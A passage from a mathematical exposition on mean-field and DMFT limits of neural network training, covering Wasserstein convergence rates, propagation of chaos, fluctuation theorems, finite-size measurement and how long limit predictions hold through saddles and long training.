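The dimension $D$ grows with the number of recorded times. In the proportional limit with $k$ neurons, a particle is a row of $k$ weights, so its values at $L$ times form a point in dimension $D=Lk$. Adding time points makes the claim more informative but can weaken the guarantee. Fournier (2022) worked out explicit constants in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*. The table applies these constants to distributions in a cube of side 1, with distance measured as the largest coordinate difference between two points.

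| Example | $D$ | Bound on the root-mean-square of $W_2$ | Particles that bring the bound to 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 neuron, 1 time | 1 | $1.05\,n^{-1/4}$ | 12,000 |
| 1 neuron, 3 times | 3 | $2.20\,n^{-1/4}$ | 234,000 |
| 2 neurons, 3 times | 6 | $2.20\,n^{-1/6}$ | 113 million |
| 3 neurons, 3 times | 9 | $1.87\,n^{-1/9}$ | 280 billion |

In low dimension these numbers are far larger than necessary for smooth distributions. For the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ the expected squared distance is exactly $1/(6n)$, so 17 particles are enough. The slow rate $n^{-1/4}$ comes from distributions with separate clusters. If $\mu$ puts half its mass at each of two points at distance 1, the sample has too much mass at one of them, by order $n^{-1/2}$. That excess must move distance 1, so the squared $W_2$ distance is also of order $n^{-1/2}$.

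In high dimension the slow rate is unavoidable even for the uniform distribution on the unit cube. Balls of radius $r$ around the $n$ particles cover a volume of at most $nv_Dr^D$, where $v_D$ is the volume of the unit ball. Most of the cube is therefore far from every particle when $r$ is small, and integrating over $r$ gives

$$W_2(\mu_n,\mu)^2\ge\frac D{D+2}\,(n\,v_D)^{-2/D}.$$

For $D=10$, the distance is at least 0.33 with 10,000 particles and at least 0.21 with a million. These bounds hold however the particles are placed, so no dependence between them can make the distance smaller than this.

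The relevant dimension can be smaller than $Lk$, though. In a wide network under gradient flow without noise, a neuron's starting weights determine its whole path in the limit. Its values at $L$ times then lie on a surface with the dimension of a single weight vector, however large $L$ is. With noise, adding time points raises the dimension, but perhaps only at a fine scale. If the values at two times typically differ by 0.01, the second time hardly matters until the $W_2$ error falls to about 0.01. Weed and Bach, in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove that the rate for the same distribution can change radically as $n$ grows.

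### Why the loss does not pay it

The $W_2$ distance controls the averages of all Lipschitz functions at once, including functions chosen after seeing the sample. One such function is the distance from a point to the nearest particle, whose average is zero over the particles but of order $n^{-1/D}$ over the cube. For a function $\varphi$ fixed in advance, the average over $n$ independent draws has variance $\operatorname{Var}(\varphi)/n$ in any dimension.

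The squared loss depends on the neurons through such averages. Let $f_m$ be a network of $m$ independent draws from $\mu$, and $f_\mu$ the infinite network. For each input, $f_m(x)$ has mean $f_\mu(x)$, so expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb E\big[R(f_m)\big]=R(f_\mu)+\frac1m\,\mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{w\sim\mu}\sigma(w^\top x)\big].$$

If $|\sigma|\le1$, the finite width adds at most $1/m$ to the loss on average, whatever the dimension. A single run also has a random term of order $1/\sqrt m$, which comes from correlation with the infinite network's error and vanishes only if that error is zero.

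### A sharp rate for a few particles

The coupling proof bounds the squared $W_2$ distance between the joint law of $k$ particles and the law of $k$ independent draws by a term of order $k/n$. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (Arnese and Lacker, 2026) improves this to order $k^2/n^2$. For one particle among 10,000, the bound on the $W_2$ error falls from order 0.01 to order 0.0001.

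In the mean-attraction model, coupling overestimates the distance to independence. In the long run, the particles behave like independent values $Z_i$ plus a common shift of order $1/\sqrt n$, so matching each particle with $Z_i$ leaves a gap of that order. But adding an independent shift of that size to a Gaussian changes its standard deviation only by order $1/n$. The exact squared distance for $k$ particles is close to $k^2/(8n^2)$ when $k$ is much smaller than $n$, so no rate faster than the new one can hold in general.

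Arnese and Lacker consider particles with

$$dY_t^i=V(m_t,Y_t^i)\,dt+\sqrt2\,\sigma\,dB_t^i,$$

where $m_t$ is the empirical distribution and the starting values are independent. Suppose first that the force is pairwise, $V(\mu,x)=\int\phi(x,y)\,\mu(dy)$ with $\phi$ Lipschitz, the case that Lacker had solved earlier. The proof measures distance by relative entropy, $\int\log\frac{d\nu}{d\mu}\,d\nu$. Let $H_k(t)$ be the relative entropy of the law of the first $k$ paths up to time $t$ with respect to $k$ independent limiting paths.

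An observer who sees only the first $k$ particles can replace the force on each of them by its conditional expectation given their paths. Girsanov's formula then gives

$$\frac{dH_k}{dt}=\frac k{4\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\Big|V(\mu_t,Y_t^1)-\mathbb E\big[V(m_t,Y_t^1)\,\big|\,\text{first }k\text{ paths}\big]\Big|^2 .$$

The force is a sum over $n$ particles, and the observer sees $k$ of them. Each of these $k$ particles contributes a deviation of size $1/n$. If the deviations are nearly uncorrelated, the mean square of their sum is of order $k/n^2$, and multiplying by the factor $k$ in front gives $k^2/n^2$.

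The unseen particles matter only if seeing the first $k$ changes what one expects of the next. When the limiting law has Gaussian-like tails, the squared effect is at most a constant times the relative entropy of particle $k+1$ given the first $k$. By the chain rule for entropy, the average of that quantity is $H_{k+1}-H_k$. Hence

$$\frac{dH_k}{dt}\le C\,\frac{k^2}{n^2}+C\,k\,(H_{k+1}-H_k),\qquad k<n,$$

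and for $k=n$ the last term is absent. This is a hierarchy like the one in Kac's gas, but here one can close it by trying $H_k=A(t)\,k^2/n^2$. Since $k\,((k+1)^2-k^2)\le3k^2$, the inequality is consistent with $A'=C(1+3A)$ and $A(0)=0$. So $H_k$ stays below $A(t)\,k^2/n^2$, with a constant that grows exponentially in time but does not depend on $n$ or $k$.

Arnese and Lacker run the argument twice to show that the deviations are nearly uncorrelated. The first pass uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality instead and gives $H_k$ of order $k^3/n^2$. The resulting bound of order $1/n^2$ for $k=3$ limits the correlations enough for the second pass. A further coupling turns the entropy bound into the same bound for the squared $W_2$ distance between whole paths, so it covers finite-time tuples.

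Their main contribution is to treat forces that are not pairwise. A wide network trained on squared loss has a pairwise force, but with logistic loss the force depends nonlinearly on the network's output, and therefore on $m_t$. They expand $V(m_t,\cdot)$ around $V(\mu_t,\cdot)$. The linear term is pairwise, and the remainder is quadratic in $m_t-\mu_t$, so it is of order $1/n$ and its square is of order $1/n^2$. Proving the bound on the square takes most of the paper and requires six bounded derivatives of $V$, in the particle's position and in the distribution. The starting law must be sub-Gaussian, and $\sigma$ must be positive. They note that sharp rates for gradient flow without noise are known only in weaker metrics.

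The force must have some smoothness in the distribution, as one of their examples shows. Particles in $\mathbb R^D$ start at zero and have independent Brownian noise. Every coordinate of every particle also drifts upwards at a speed equal to the Wasserstein-1 distance (the smallest mean displacement) between $m_t$ and the Gaussian law of Brownian motion at time $t$. This force is Lipschitz in the distribution. In the limit the distance is zero, so each particle is a Brownian motion. But $n$ points are always at least of order $n^{-1/D}$ away from a Gaussian, so the particles in a finite system drift upwards at a speed of at least that order. The law of a single particle is therefore also at least of order $n^{-1/D}$ away from its limit.

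Under two further conditions the rate $k^2/n^2$ holds uniformly over all times, for the joint law at each single time. The force must bring any two solutions together at some rate $\lambda>0$, in the sense that

$$\mathbb E\big[(V(\mathcal L(X),X)-V(\mathcal L(Y),Y))\cdot(X-Y)\big]\le-\lambda\,\mathbb E|X-Y|^2$$

for all random $X$ and $Y$ with finite second moments, where $\mathcal L(X)$ is the law of $X$. And the interaction must be weak: the derivative of $V$ with respect to the distribution must have squared norm below $\lambda^2/3$. In the mean-attraction model $\lambda=a$ and the derivative is $b$, so the theorem requires $b<0.58\,a$. The case $a=b=1$ violates this, yet its exact solution has the sharp rate at all times. Arnese and Lacker also suspect that the weakness condition is unnecessary.

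The condition on $\lambda$ is a more serious obstacle for neural networks. For noisy gradient descent, it requires the loss to be strongly convex in the positions of the neurons, but the loss of a wide network is generally convex only along mixtures of neuron distributions. The paper leaves the case of mixture convexity open.

### Fluctuations of a trained network

A central limit theorem describes the error of order $1/\sqrt m$ in a single run. Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, study gradient flow on a fixed dataset for a network of width $m$ with independent starting weights. Let $f_t^{(m)}$ be its output and $f_t$ the output of the infinite network. As $m\to\infty$, the scaled error $\sqrt m\,(f_t^{(m)}-f_t)$ converges in law to a random function $g_t$ that solves

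$$g_t(x)+\int_0^t\mathbb E_{x'}\big[\Gamma_{t,s}(x,x')\,g_s(x')\big]\,ds=\bar g_t(x),$$

where $x'$ is a random training input. On the right, $\bar g_t$ is the scaled error of a network built from the independent copies in the coupling proof. The kernel $\Gamma_{t,s}$ describes how the neurons respond: an output error at time $s$ enters the gradient, moves all the neurons and changes the output at time $t$.

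In the linear example from the coupling section, $\bar g$ is constant and the equation reduces to $g_t+\int_0^tg_s\,ds=\bar g$, whose solution is the decay $g_t=e^{-t}\bar g$ found there. Training corrects the error caused by the random start, but this error remains permanently in the independent copies.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar, more general result. Under any of several sets of conditions on how training converges, the long-time average of $\mathbb E\|g_t\|^2$ over the training inputs is at most the value obtained by drawing fresh neurons from the final distribution. If the infinite network fits the training data exactly, and fast enough, that average is zero, so the error on the training inputs eventually becomes smaller than order $1/\sqrt m$. Both results let the width go to infinity before the training time, so they do not show how wide a network must be for a very long run.

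### Finite-size bounds when training reuses data

For gradient descent on a fixed dataset in the proportional limit, the known bounds are weaker. Han (2024), in *Entrywise dynamics and universality of general first order methods*, treats any fixed coordinate after $t$ steps and compares the expectation of a smooth function of it with two other values. Replacing the data by other light-tailed data with the same variances changes it by at most

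$$(C\log n)^{ct^3}\,n^{-1/2}.$$

For Gaussian data, the difference from the state-evolution prediction is at most

$$(C\log n)^{ct^5}\,n^{-1/c^t}.$$

These bounds hold uniformly over coordinates, even when the data entries have different variances. For gradient descent with a ridge penalty in a linear model, they imply that each coordinate's error is approximately a multiple of its true value plus Gaussian noise. This may hold even when the loss is nonconvex.

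These bounds are of little use as numerical guarantees, because the exponent in the second bound shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If $c$ were 2, the factor $n^{-1/32}$ after five steps with $n=10^6$ would still be 0.65, before multiplying by the logarithms. The first bound tends to zero as long as $t$ is much smaller than $(\log n/\log\log n)^{1/3}$, which is about 1.7 at $n=10^6$. Han's result is valuable because it allows the number of steps to grow with $n$ at all, which is enough to extend results about gradient descent to the estimator it converges to.

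For Gaussian data, *Dimension-Free Bounds for Generalized First-Order Methods via Gaussian Coupling* (Reeves, 2025) directly couples the iterates to a conditionally Gaussian process with the state-evolution covariances. The bounds do not depend on the dimension, and a lower bound in Wasserstein distance shows that they are sharp. The method's update functions may also mix coordinates.

*A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning* (Panahi, 2026) shows that, for data from a mixture of Gaussians, the training process with some extra noise has exactly the same law at every finite size as a process resembling the DMFT limit. This second process also has Gaussian forcing and memory terms, but its covariances and memory coefficients are random. As the system grows, these become deterministic, and the extra noise can be removed. This proves the DMFT limit for a fixed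 number of steps, assuming that the solution's averages concentrate, but without an explicit rate.

The extra noise is a problem at finite size. Its strength depends on a real parameter $z$ through the factor $1+z^2$, so removing it would require $z^2=-1$, which no real $z$ satisfies. Panahi conjectures that expectations computed for real $z$ can be continued analytically to that value. In the experiment, the continuation uses only the values at $z=0$ and $z=1$. If the expectation $H$ is roughly linear in $z^2$, its value at $z^2=-1$ is approximately $2H(0)-H(1)$. For a perceptron with a smoothed ReLU, 2000 samples and 2000 parameters, the predicted variance around the DMFT curve is close to the variance measured over 100,000 runs, but the prediction is inaccurate for the exact ReLU.

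All three results concern discrete steps. Applying them to gradient flow would require keeping the bound small as the step size goes to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity. So they do not give a rate at which the finite-time tuples of gradient flow approach the DMFT limit in $W_2$, and in practice one has to measure it.

### Measuring the error by changing the size

The measurement consists of training at several sizes and seeing how fast the gap closes.

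1. Choose at least four sizes, each twice the previous one, and keep everything else in the limit fixed. In the proportional limit, this means $n/d$, the ratio of learning rate to batch size and the number of epochs. For wide networks, keep the dataset and scale the learning rate with the width.
2. At each size, run many independent trials, redrawing whatever the theorem treats as random.
3. For each quantity, compute the mean over trials minus the limit, and the standard deviation over trials.
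4. Plot both against size on logarithmic axes and fit a line to each.

| Gap | Expected slope |
| --- | --- |
| Mean loss over trials, minus the limit | $-1$ |
| Standard deviation of the loss over trials | $-1/2$ |
| Root-mean-square $W_2$ error of $D$-dimensional tuples with a smooth law, $D>4$ | $-1/D$ |

Theorems establish the first slope for smooth averages in many mean-field systems. For reused data the slope is only expected, but the regression example from the previous section supports it. In that example, the final test error exceeds its limit of 2 by $1/(d-1)$ on average. The slope of this gap is $-1.08$ between $d=10$ and $d=20$, and $-1.01$ between $d=100$ and $d=200$.

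In this example, the standard deviation over trials is about $2/\sqrt d$, so reducing the standard error of the mean to half the gap takes about $16d$ trials. That is 1600 trials at $d=100$, but only about 200 at $d=10$. The systematic gap is therefore best measured in small systems, as long as the slope has settled.

If the limit is unknown, or the solver for it is not accurate enough, one can estimate the limit from the means at two sizes. When the gap between the mean and the limit is proportional to $1/d$, taking twice the mean at size $2d$ and subtracting the mean at size $d$ cancels the gap. In the regression example, the means at $d=10$ and $d=20$ are 2.111 and 2.053, which gives an estimate of 1.994.

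Chen and colleagues tested only the fluctuations, which can be measured without knowing the limit. They trained ReLU networks of widths $m$ from 128 to 2048 to imitate a network with two neurons, with 20 random starts per width. For each width they plotted $m$ times the mean squared distance between a network's output and the average output of the 20 networks. If the fluctuations are of order $1/\sqrt m$, these curves coincide. The test would not detect a systematic difference from the infinite network, since that difference affects all 20 networks alike.

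The right baseline for the $W_2$ error of a histogram is a sample of independent draws from the limiting law, with as many particles as the real system and its $W_2$ distance to the limit computed in the same way. If the real system is no further from the limit than this sample, the dependence between particles is not the problem, and a larger system would improve the histogram only by adding points.

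A gap that stops shrinking has a different cause. If the mean levels off, the solver may be inaccurate, or the equations may describe a different algorithm, such as SGF instead of SGD. If the standard deviation levels off, some random quantity affects all the particles together, like the bias of the coin in the first section.

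## How long in training the prediction holds

The limit theorems fix a training time $t$ and then let the system size $n$ grow. In practice, $n$ is fixed and training continues until the loss stops improving. The order of the limits matters because a quantity such as $t/n$ tends to 0 as $n$ grows at fixed $t$, but to infinity as $t$ grows at fixed $n$. So a theorem can hold at every fixed time even though its prediction fails for any system of fixed size that is trained long enough.

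An explicit error bound gives a time up to which the prediction is guaranteed to be accurate. The coupling proof for wide networks bounds the mean squared distance between a neuron and its independent copy by roughly $e^{2Lt}/m$, where $m$ is the width and $L$ collects the Lipschitz constants. With $L=1$, the exponential is about 22,000 at $t=5$ and 485 million at $t=10$, and the bound is useful only for widths well above these values. A network of width $m$ therefore has a guarantee only up to about $t=\log(m)/(2L)$, which is 4.6 for 10,000 neurons and 6.9 for a million.

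### Three systems with the same limit

Whether the error actually grows this fast depends on the dynamics, as the mean-attraction model from the first section illustrates. In that model, each of the $n$ noisy particles is pulled towards zero with strength $a$ and towards the current mean $M$ with strength $b$.

Suppose all particles start at zero and $a+b=1$. In the limit equation the mean stays at zero, so a typical particle follows $dX=-X\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB$ for any value of $a$, and its variance tends to 1. In the finite system, the variance of the mean $M$ changes at rate $-2a\operatorname{Var}(M)+2/n$, as before.

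| $a$ | $b$ | Variance of the mean | Time at which it reaches 1, $n=100$ | The same, $n=10^6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | $(1-e^{-2t})/n$ | Never | Never |
| 0 | 1 | $2t/n$ | 50 | 500,000 |
| $-1$ | 2 | $(e^{2t}-1)/n$ | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Once the variance of the mean reaches 1, the particles' common shift is as large as the spread that the limit predicts, and the prediction is useless. For $a=0$ this happens near $t=n/2$, so doubling the number of particles doubles how long the prediction holds. For $a=-1$ the origin repels the mean, and using 10,000 times as many particles only triples that time.

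The limiting law of a particle is the same in all three cases, so we have to perturb the limit equation to find out how long the prediction will last. If the mean starts slightly away from zero, it returns to zero for $a=1$, stays where it is for $a=0$, and moves further away for $a=-1$.

In the runaway case, the mean for large $t$ is close to $e^tG/\sqrt n$, where $G$ is a standard Gaussian variable determined by the early noise. At time $\frac12\log n+s$ the mean is therefore about $e^sG$, which is still random for large $n$, so the prediction fails. The particles are still nearly independent given $G$, but not otherwise, because the whole population moves up in some runs and down in others, like the tosses of a coin with a random bias.

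For $a=0$, a smaller change is enough, which is to apply the prediction only to the deviations $X_i-M$. Their variance stays close to 1 forever, so the limit describes the shape of the population at all times but not its location. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (Chen, Ren and Wang, 2023) mentions earlier results of this kind. If a model has no preferred location, it has a continuum of stationary laws, and propagation of chaos holds for all times only up to a translation.

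### Leaving a saddle

In training, the case $a=-1$ arises at saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but the loss decreases in some direction. Suppose the labels depend on the data only through one direction $\theta^*$. A random initial weight vector has an overlap $q$ with this direction (the cosine of the angle between them) of order $1/\sqrt d$. If the gradient increases the overlap at rate $\dot q=\kappa q$, then $q$ is about $e^{\kappa t}/\sqrt d$ and becomes of order one at

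$$t\approx\frac{\log d}{2\kappa}.$$

In the limit $d\to\infty$, the overlap is zero at every fixed $t$, so the theory predicts that learning never begins. With $d=1000$ and $\kappa=1$, however, it begins at about $t=3.5$. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) includes a similar step in its analysis, where a weight takes time at most of order $\log F$ to grow by a factor $F$ during one phase of training. Growing from $1/\sqrt d$ to order one means $F=\sqrt d$.

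The information exponent of a target is the number $k$ for which the gradient along $\theta^*$ is of order $q^{k-1}$ when the overlap $q$ is small. The exponential escape above is the case $k=2$, and saddles with larger $k$ are flatter. For $k=4$, $q$ follows $\dot q=q^3$ and grows from $1/\sqrt d$ to 1 in time $(d-1)/2$, or about 500 for $d=1000$.

Because the data dimension $d$ stays fixed as the width grows, the infinite-width network does leave the saddle. The number of neurons that the coupling bound requires for a finite network to follow it depends on the training time $t$. At $t=\frac12\log d$, the factor $e^{2Lt}$ is $d^L$, and a width that grows like a power of $d$ is enough. At $t=d/2$, the factor is $e^{Ld}$, and the bound is useless unless the width grows exponentially in $d$.

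### Contraction from confinement and noise

One way to get a bound for all times is to show that past errors decay. This can be done by comparing two solutions of the limit equation driven by the same noise, as in the coupling proof. *Exponential Ergodicity of Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics by Synchronous Coupling* (Aboubacrine Assadek, 2025) assumes that an external force pulls any two particles together at rate at least $\lambda$ and that the interaction has strength at most $c<\lambda$. The $W_2$ distance between two solutions then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-(\lambda-c)t}$, and the finite system stays close to independent copies uniformly in time.

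In the mean-attraction model with $b>0$, the pull is $a+b$ and the interaction is $b$, so the condition becomes $a>0$. The errors in the table above change from bounded to growing at the same threshold. The theorem also requires the force at the origin to be bounded over all distributions, which this model violates, but the same calculation works. If the interaction is too strong, the limit equation may have several stationary laws. Random fluctuations can then determine which one a finite system approaches, and no bound can hold for all times without further assumptions.

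Convergence to a single stationary law can extend a bound from short times to all times. Suppose that the squared error is at most $e^{Ct}/n$, that the finite system and the limit approach their stationary laws like $e^{-ct}$, and that those laws differ by at most order $1/n$. The first bound controls the error up to time $T=\log n/(C+c)$, and the other two assumptions control it afterwards. At time $T$, both $e^{Ct}/n$ and $e^{-ct}$ equal $n^{-c/(C+c)}$, so the squared error never exceeds this order.

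The force on a neuron does not in general pull all neurons together, so neural networks need a different source of contraction. Mean-field Langevin dynamics adds independent Brownian noise to each neuron. Chen, Ren and Wang study it for loss functions that are convex along mixtures of neuron distributions, as the squared loss is. Freeze the distribution of the neurons. Each neuron then diffuses in a fixed potential $V$, and its stationary law $\pi$ has a density proportional to $e^{-V}$. The main assumption is a logarithmic Sobolev inequality: for some $\rho>0$, whatever the frozen distribution, every law $\nu$ satisfies

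$$4\rho\int\log\frac{d\nu}{d\pi}\,d\nu\;\le\;\int\Big|\nabla\log\frac{d\nu}{d\pi}\Big|^2d\nu .$$

The left side contains the relative entropy of $\nu$ with respect to $\pi$. The right side is the rate at which diffusion in the frozen potential reduces this entropy, so the entropy decays at least as fast as $e^{-4\rho t}$.

Under these assumptions and some smoothness, and allowing strong interaction, Chen, Ren and Wang compare the joint law of all $n$ particles with the law of $n$ independent draws from the limit's stationary law. The squared $W_2$ distance between them, divided by $n$, decays exponentially to a level of order $1/n$, at a rate that does not depend on $n$. If the particles start independently, the corresponding distance to $n$ independent draws from the limiting law at the same time tends to zero as $n$ grows, uniformly over all times.

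The required training time depends on the size of $\rho$. Suppose the noise has temperature $\tau$, so that $\pi$ is proportional to $e^{-V/\tau}$, and $V$ is a quadratic plus bumps with total height $h$. A standard perturbation lemma of Holley and Stroock guarantees only that the bumps reduce the convergence rate by at most a factor $e^{h/\tau}$. With $h=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. The same number appears in the coupling bound at $t=5$, but here it multiplies the training time instead of the width. Low loss usually requires low temperature. Glasgow and Bruna therefore regard the noise as moving the exponential factor into the running time, and note that feature learning typically requires lowering the noise gradually.

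### Fast decay of the loss

Glasgow and Bruna obtain a bound for all times without noise. They start from an equation for the gap $\Delta_i$ between a neuron and its independent copy $\bar w_i$:

$$\dot\Delta_i=D_i\Delta_i-\frac1m\sum_jH_{ij}\Delta_j-S_i+\epsilon_i .$$

Here $S_i$ is the sampling error from the coupling proof, of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ up to logarithms, and $\epsilon_i$ contains smaller terms, including some that are quadratic in the gaps. The two matrices are

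$$D_i=\mathbb E\big[(f^*-f_t)(x)\,\sigma''(\bar w_i^\top x)\,xx^\top\big],\qquad H_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(\bar w_i^\top x)\,\sigma'(\bar w_j^\top x)\,xx^\top\big],$$

where $f^*(x)$ is the mean label at $x$ and $f_t$ is the output of the infinite network. $D_i$ describes how a neuron's velocity changes when the neuron itself moves, and $H_{ij}$ how it responds to a displacement of neuron $j$.

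The usual proof bounds both terms by their absolute size, although the interaction always helps. Taking the inner product with the gaps gives

$$\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\Delta_i^\top H_{ij}\Delta_j=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac1m\sum_i\sigma'(\bar w_i^\top x)\,x^\top\Delta_i\Big)^2\Big]\ge0 .$$

The right side is, to first order, the mean squared change in the output that the gaps cause.

Only $D_i$ can amplify the gaps, and it contains the error $f^*-f_t$ of the infinite network. Let $\mathcal L_t$ be the mean square of that error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the norm of $D_i$ is at most $C\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}$, with a constant $C$ that depends on the activation and the data. As the network learns, the amplification stops. Over the whole of training its total factor is at most

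$$\exp\Big(C\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}\,dt\Big),$$

which is finite if the loss decays faster than $t^{-2}$.

The sampling error continues to push the neurons after the amplification has stopped, so the gaps may still grow in proportion to $t$. As an example, let $X$ be the gap along one direction in parameter space, with $\dot X=-\lambda X+\sqrt\lambda\,\varepsilon$ and $X(0)=0$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $H$ and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the output error due to sampling. Then $X$ tends to $\varepsilon/\sqrt\lambda$, which is 1 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, but the corresponding output error, $\sqrt\lambda X$, never exceeds 0.01. The neurons can therefore drift far in directions that hardly affect the output. For this reason, Glasgow and Bruna bound only the output, and they suspect that a uniform bound in Wasserstein distance may be impossible when $H$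 has eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero.

The quadratic terms limit this argument to times up to about $m^{1/6}$. After that a simpler fact takes over: gradient flow never increases the loss of the finite network. If both networks have a small loss at time $m^{1/6}$, both stay close to $f^*$ from then on, and hence to each other. If $\mathcal L_t$ decays like $t^{-c}$ with $c>2$, the mean squared difference between the two outputs is at most

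$$\operatorname{poly}(d)\;m^{-\min(1,\,c/6)}$$

at all times, up to logarithms. The table takes $\mathcal L_t=(1+t)^{-c}$ and, in the last column, sets every constant and every factor of $d$ to 1.

| Decay exponent $c$ | $\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}\,dt$ | Bound | Width for a bound of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | 10 | $m^{-0.37}$ | 280,000 |
| 3 | 2 | $m^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 | $m^{-2/3}$ | 1000 |
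| 6 | 0.5 | $m^{-1}$ | 100 |

The actual constants are exponential in the integral, so the effect of slow decay is even larger than the last column shows. At $c=2$ the integral up to time $T$ grows like $\log T$, so the amplification is a power of $T$. A bound for all times still holds, but its exponent in $m$ is only $1/(3+5C)$. An initial phase of length $B$ before the loss starts to fall multiplies the required width by a factor exponential in $B$. For a saddle with $B$ of order $\log d$, that factor is a power of $d$.

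The long-time version of the previous section's central limit theorem needs only decay like $t^{-4}$ to give an error of order $1/m$, because the quadratic terms vanish when the width goes to infinity first.

Glasgow and Bruna show that if the integral is finite, the neurons' paths converge and the limiting network represents $f^*$ exactly. The condition on the integral therefore also excludes any target that the infinite network cannot fit.

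They tested whether the integral converges by training both layers of a ReLU network with 32,768 neurons, a stand-in for the infinite network, up to time 512. The targets depended on one input direction and had four degrees of smoothness. In dimension 2, the integral kept growing for the roughest target and levelled off for the others. This fits the theoretical local decay rate for the roughest target, $t^{-2}$, which is exactly the critical rate. In dimension 128, the integral levelled off for all four. In a separate computation with neurons on a sphere, the loss for a target distribution with singularities went to zero, but too slowly for the theorem to apply.

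These experiments check the assumption, not the bound, and the theorem does not cover ReLU. The larger concern is that the assumption may often fail. Glasgow and Bruna point to empirical scaling laws, in which the loss on many tasks falls more slowly than $t^{-2}$. They don't know whether the prediction fails in such cases or only the proof does.

### Very long escapes

For flat saddles, the initial phase lasts for a time that grows like a power of $d$, so an error bound that grows exponentially with the length of the phase is useless. The earlier paper *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) deals with this case by using the fact that in some problems a neuron amplifies errors only while it is moving quickly.

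The equation $\dot q=q^{k-1}$ illustrates why this helps. A small error $\Delta$ in $q$ grows at rate

$$\frac{\dot\Delta}\Delta=(k-1)\,q^{k-2}=(k-1)\,\frac{\dot q}q .$$

Integrating the growth rate over the escape shows that the error grows by a factor of $(q_{\text{end}}/q_{\text{start}})^{k-1}$, however long the escape takes. For $k=4$ and $d=1000$, the overlap grows from $1/\sqrt{1000}$ to 1, so the factor is $1000^{3/2}$, or about 32,000. A Gronwall bound would use the largest growth rate, 3, for the whole escape time of 500, giving a factor of $e^{1500}$.

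The theorem assumes that a finite number of "teacher" neurons generates the labels and that neurons close to a teacher see a strongly convex landscape. It also assumes that the average sensitivity of the neurons to a disturbance of one of them is at most of order $1/T$, where $T$ is the time needed to learn the target. There are further symmetry and regularity conditions, and the three authors do not believe that all of them are necessary. With $n$ training samples, the error up to time $T$ is then at most

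$$\frac{\operatorname{poly}(d,t)}{\min(\sqrt m,\sqrt n)} .$$

Glasgow and colleagues state this for the Wasserstein-1 distance between the neurons and the limiting distribution. As stated, it cannot hold at time zero if the starting weights are uniform on a high-dimensional sphere, because independent draws approach the uniform distribution far more slowly than $1/\sqrt m$. The coupling controls the average gap between neurons and their copies, which is enough to control the output. With $d^{O(k)}$ neurons and samples, the finite network can learn a target with one relevant direction and information exponent $k\ge4$.

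### Reused data

Both results for wide networks need many samples per dimension. In the bound that holds for all times, a finite dataset adds an error of at least order $(d/n)^{1/4}$, up to logarithms, and $(d/n)^{1/4}$ is 0.1 even with 10,000 samples per dimension. When $n$ and $d$ are comparable, one has to use the DMFT equations, and the theorems for those equations cover only bounded times.

For some problems, a theorem that holds up to a fixed time is enough. In linear regression with two samples per dimension, the eigenvalues that set the speed of gradient flow stay above about 0.086 as $d$ grows. The distance to the final solution therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-0.086t}$ for all large $d$, and by $t=50$ it is below 1.4% of its initial value. The parameters change very little after that, so the theorem at $t=50$ also describes the end of training.

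With one sample per dimension, the eigenvalues extend down to zero, and the two limits disagree even though the loss is convex. If the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the noise adds about $0.66\,\sigma^2\sqrt t$ to the test error at large $t$, by an analogue of the test error formula in the section on solving the equations. The test error therefore grows without bound in the high-dimensional limit. At finite $d$, the smallest eigenvalue is of order $1/d^2$, so the growth stops at a time of order $d^2$.

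Saddles are a further difficulty in nonconvex problems. Celentano and colleagues acknowledge that in some interesting cases gradient methods learn nothing until a time of order $\log d$. They cite two papers that build on their theorem to study such cases, by Troiani and colleagues (2025) and by Montanari and Wang. They expect that their proof technique can be extended beyond bounded times, but they do not carry out the extension.

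*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies full-batch gradient descent on the first layer of a network with a fixed number of neurons. The labels depend on a few directions in the data. A direction is "hard" if the label and the other relevant directions give no information about the mean of the data along it. For example, if $y=(x^\top\theta^*)^2$, the samples $x$ and $-x$ have the same label, so the label does not reveal the sign of $x^\top\theta^*$. After any fixed number of steps, the overlap of the weights with the hard directions tends to zero as $n$ and $d$ grow.

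The DMFT limit still gives information about what happens next. Montanari and Wang use it to compute the spectrum of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, at the weights reached by gradient descent after $t$ steps. If $\delta=n/d$ exceeds a threshold $\delta_{\text{NN}}(t)$, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue separate from the rest of the spectrum, and its eigenvector is correlated with the hard directions. The loss then curves downwards towards the target. An overlap of order $1/\sqrt d$ should grow exponentially along this eigenvector and become visible after about $\log d$ steps.

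Montanari and Wang prove the statements about the Hessian. They hypothesize that gradient descent then follows the eigenvector for $\log d$ steps, and they support this with simulations. They trained a single neuron with a GeLU activation (a smooth relative of ReLU) on the squared labels above, in dimensions from 1000 to 4000, with 60 trials for each setting. The limit of $\delta_{\text{NN}}(t)$ at large $t$ is about 6.0, which agrees well with the number of samples per dimension at which training started to succeed. A spectral method can find the direction with more than 0.5 samples per dimension, so this neuron needs about twelve times as many.

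The same explanation accounts for a delay in learning. In one run with $d=5000$ and 17.5 samples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Later the neuron aligned with the target, and the gap between the two losses closed. Near the threshold, the negative eigenvalue is barely separated from the others, and the delay becomes longer.

### Ageing

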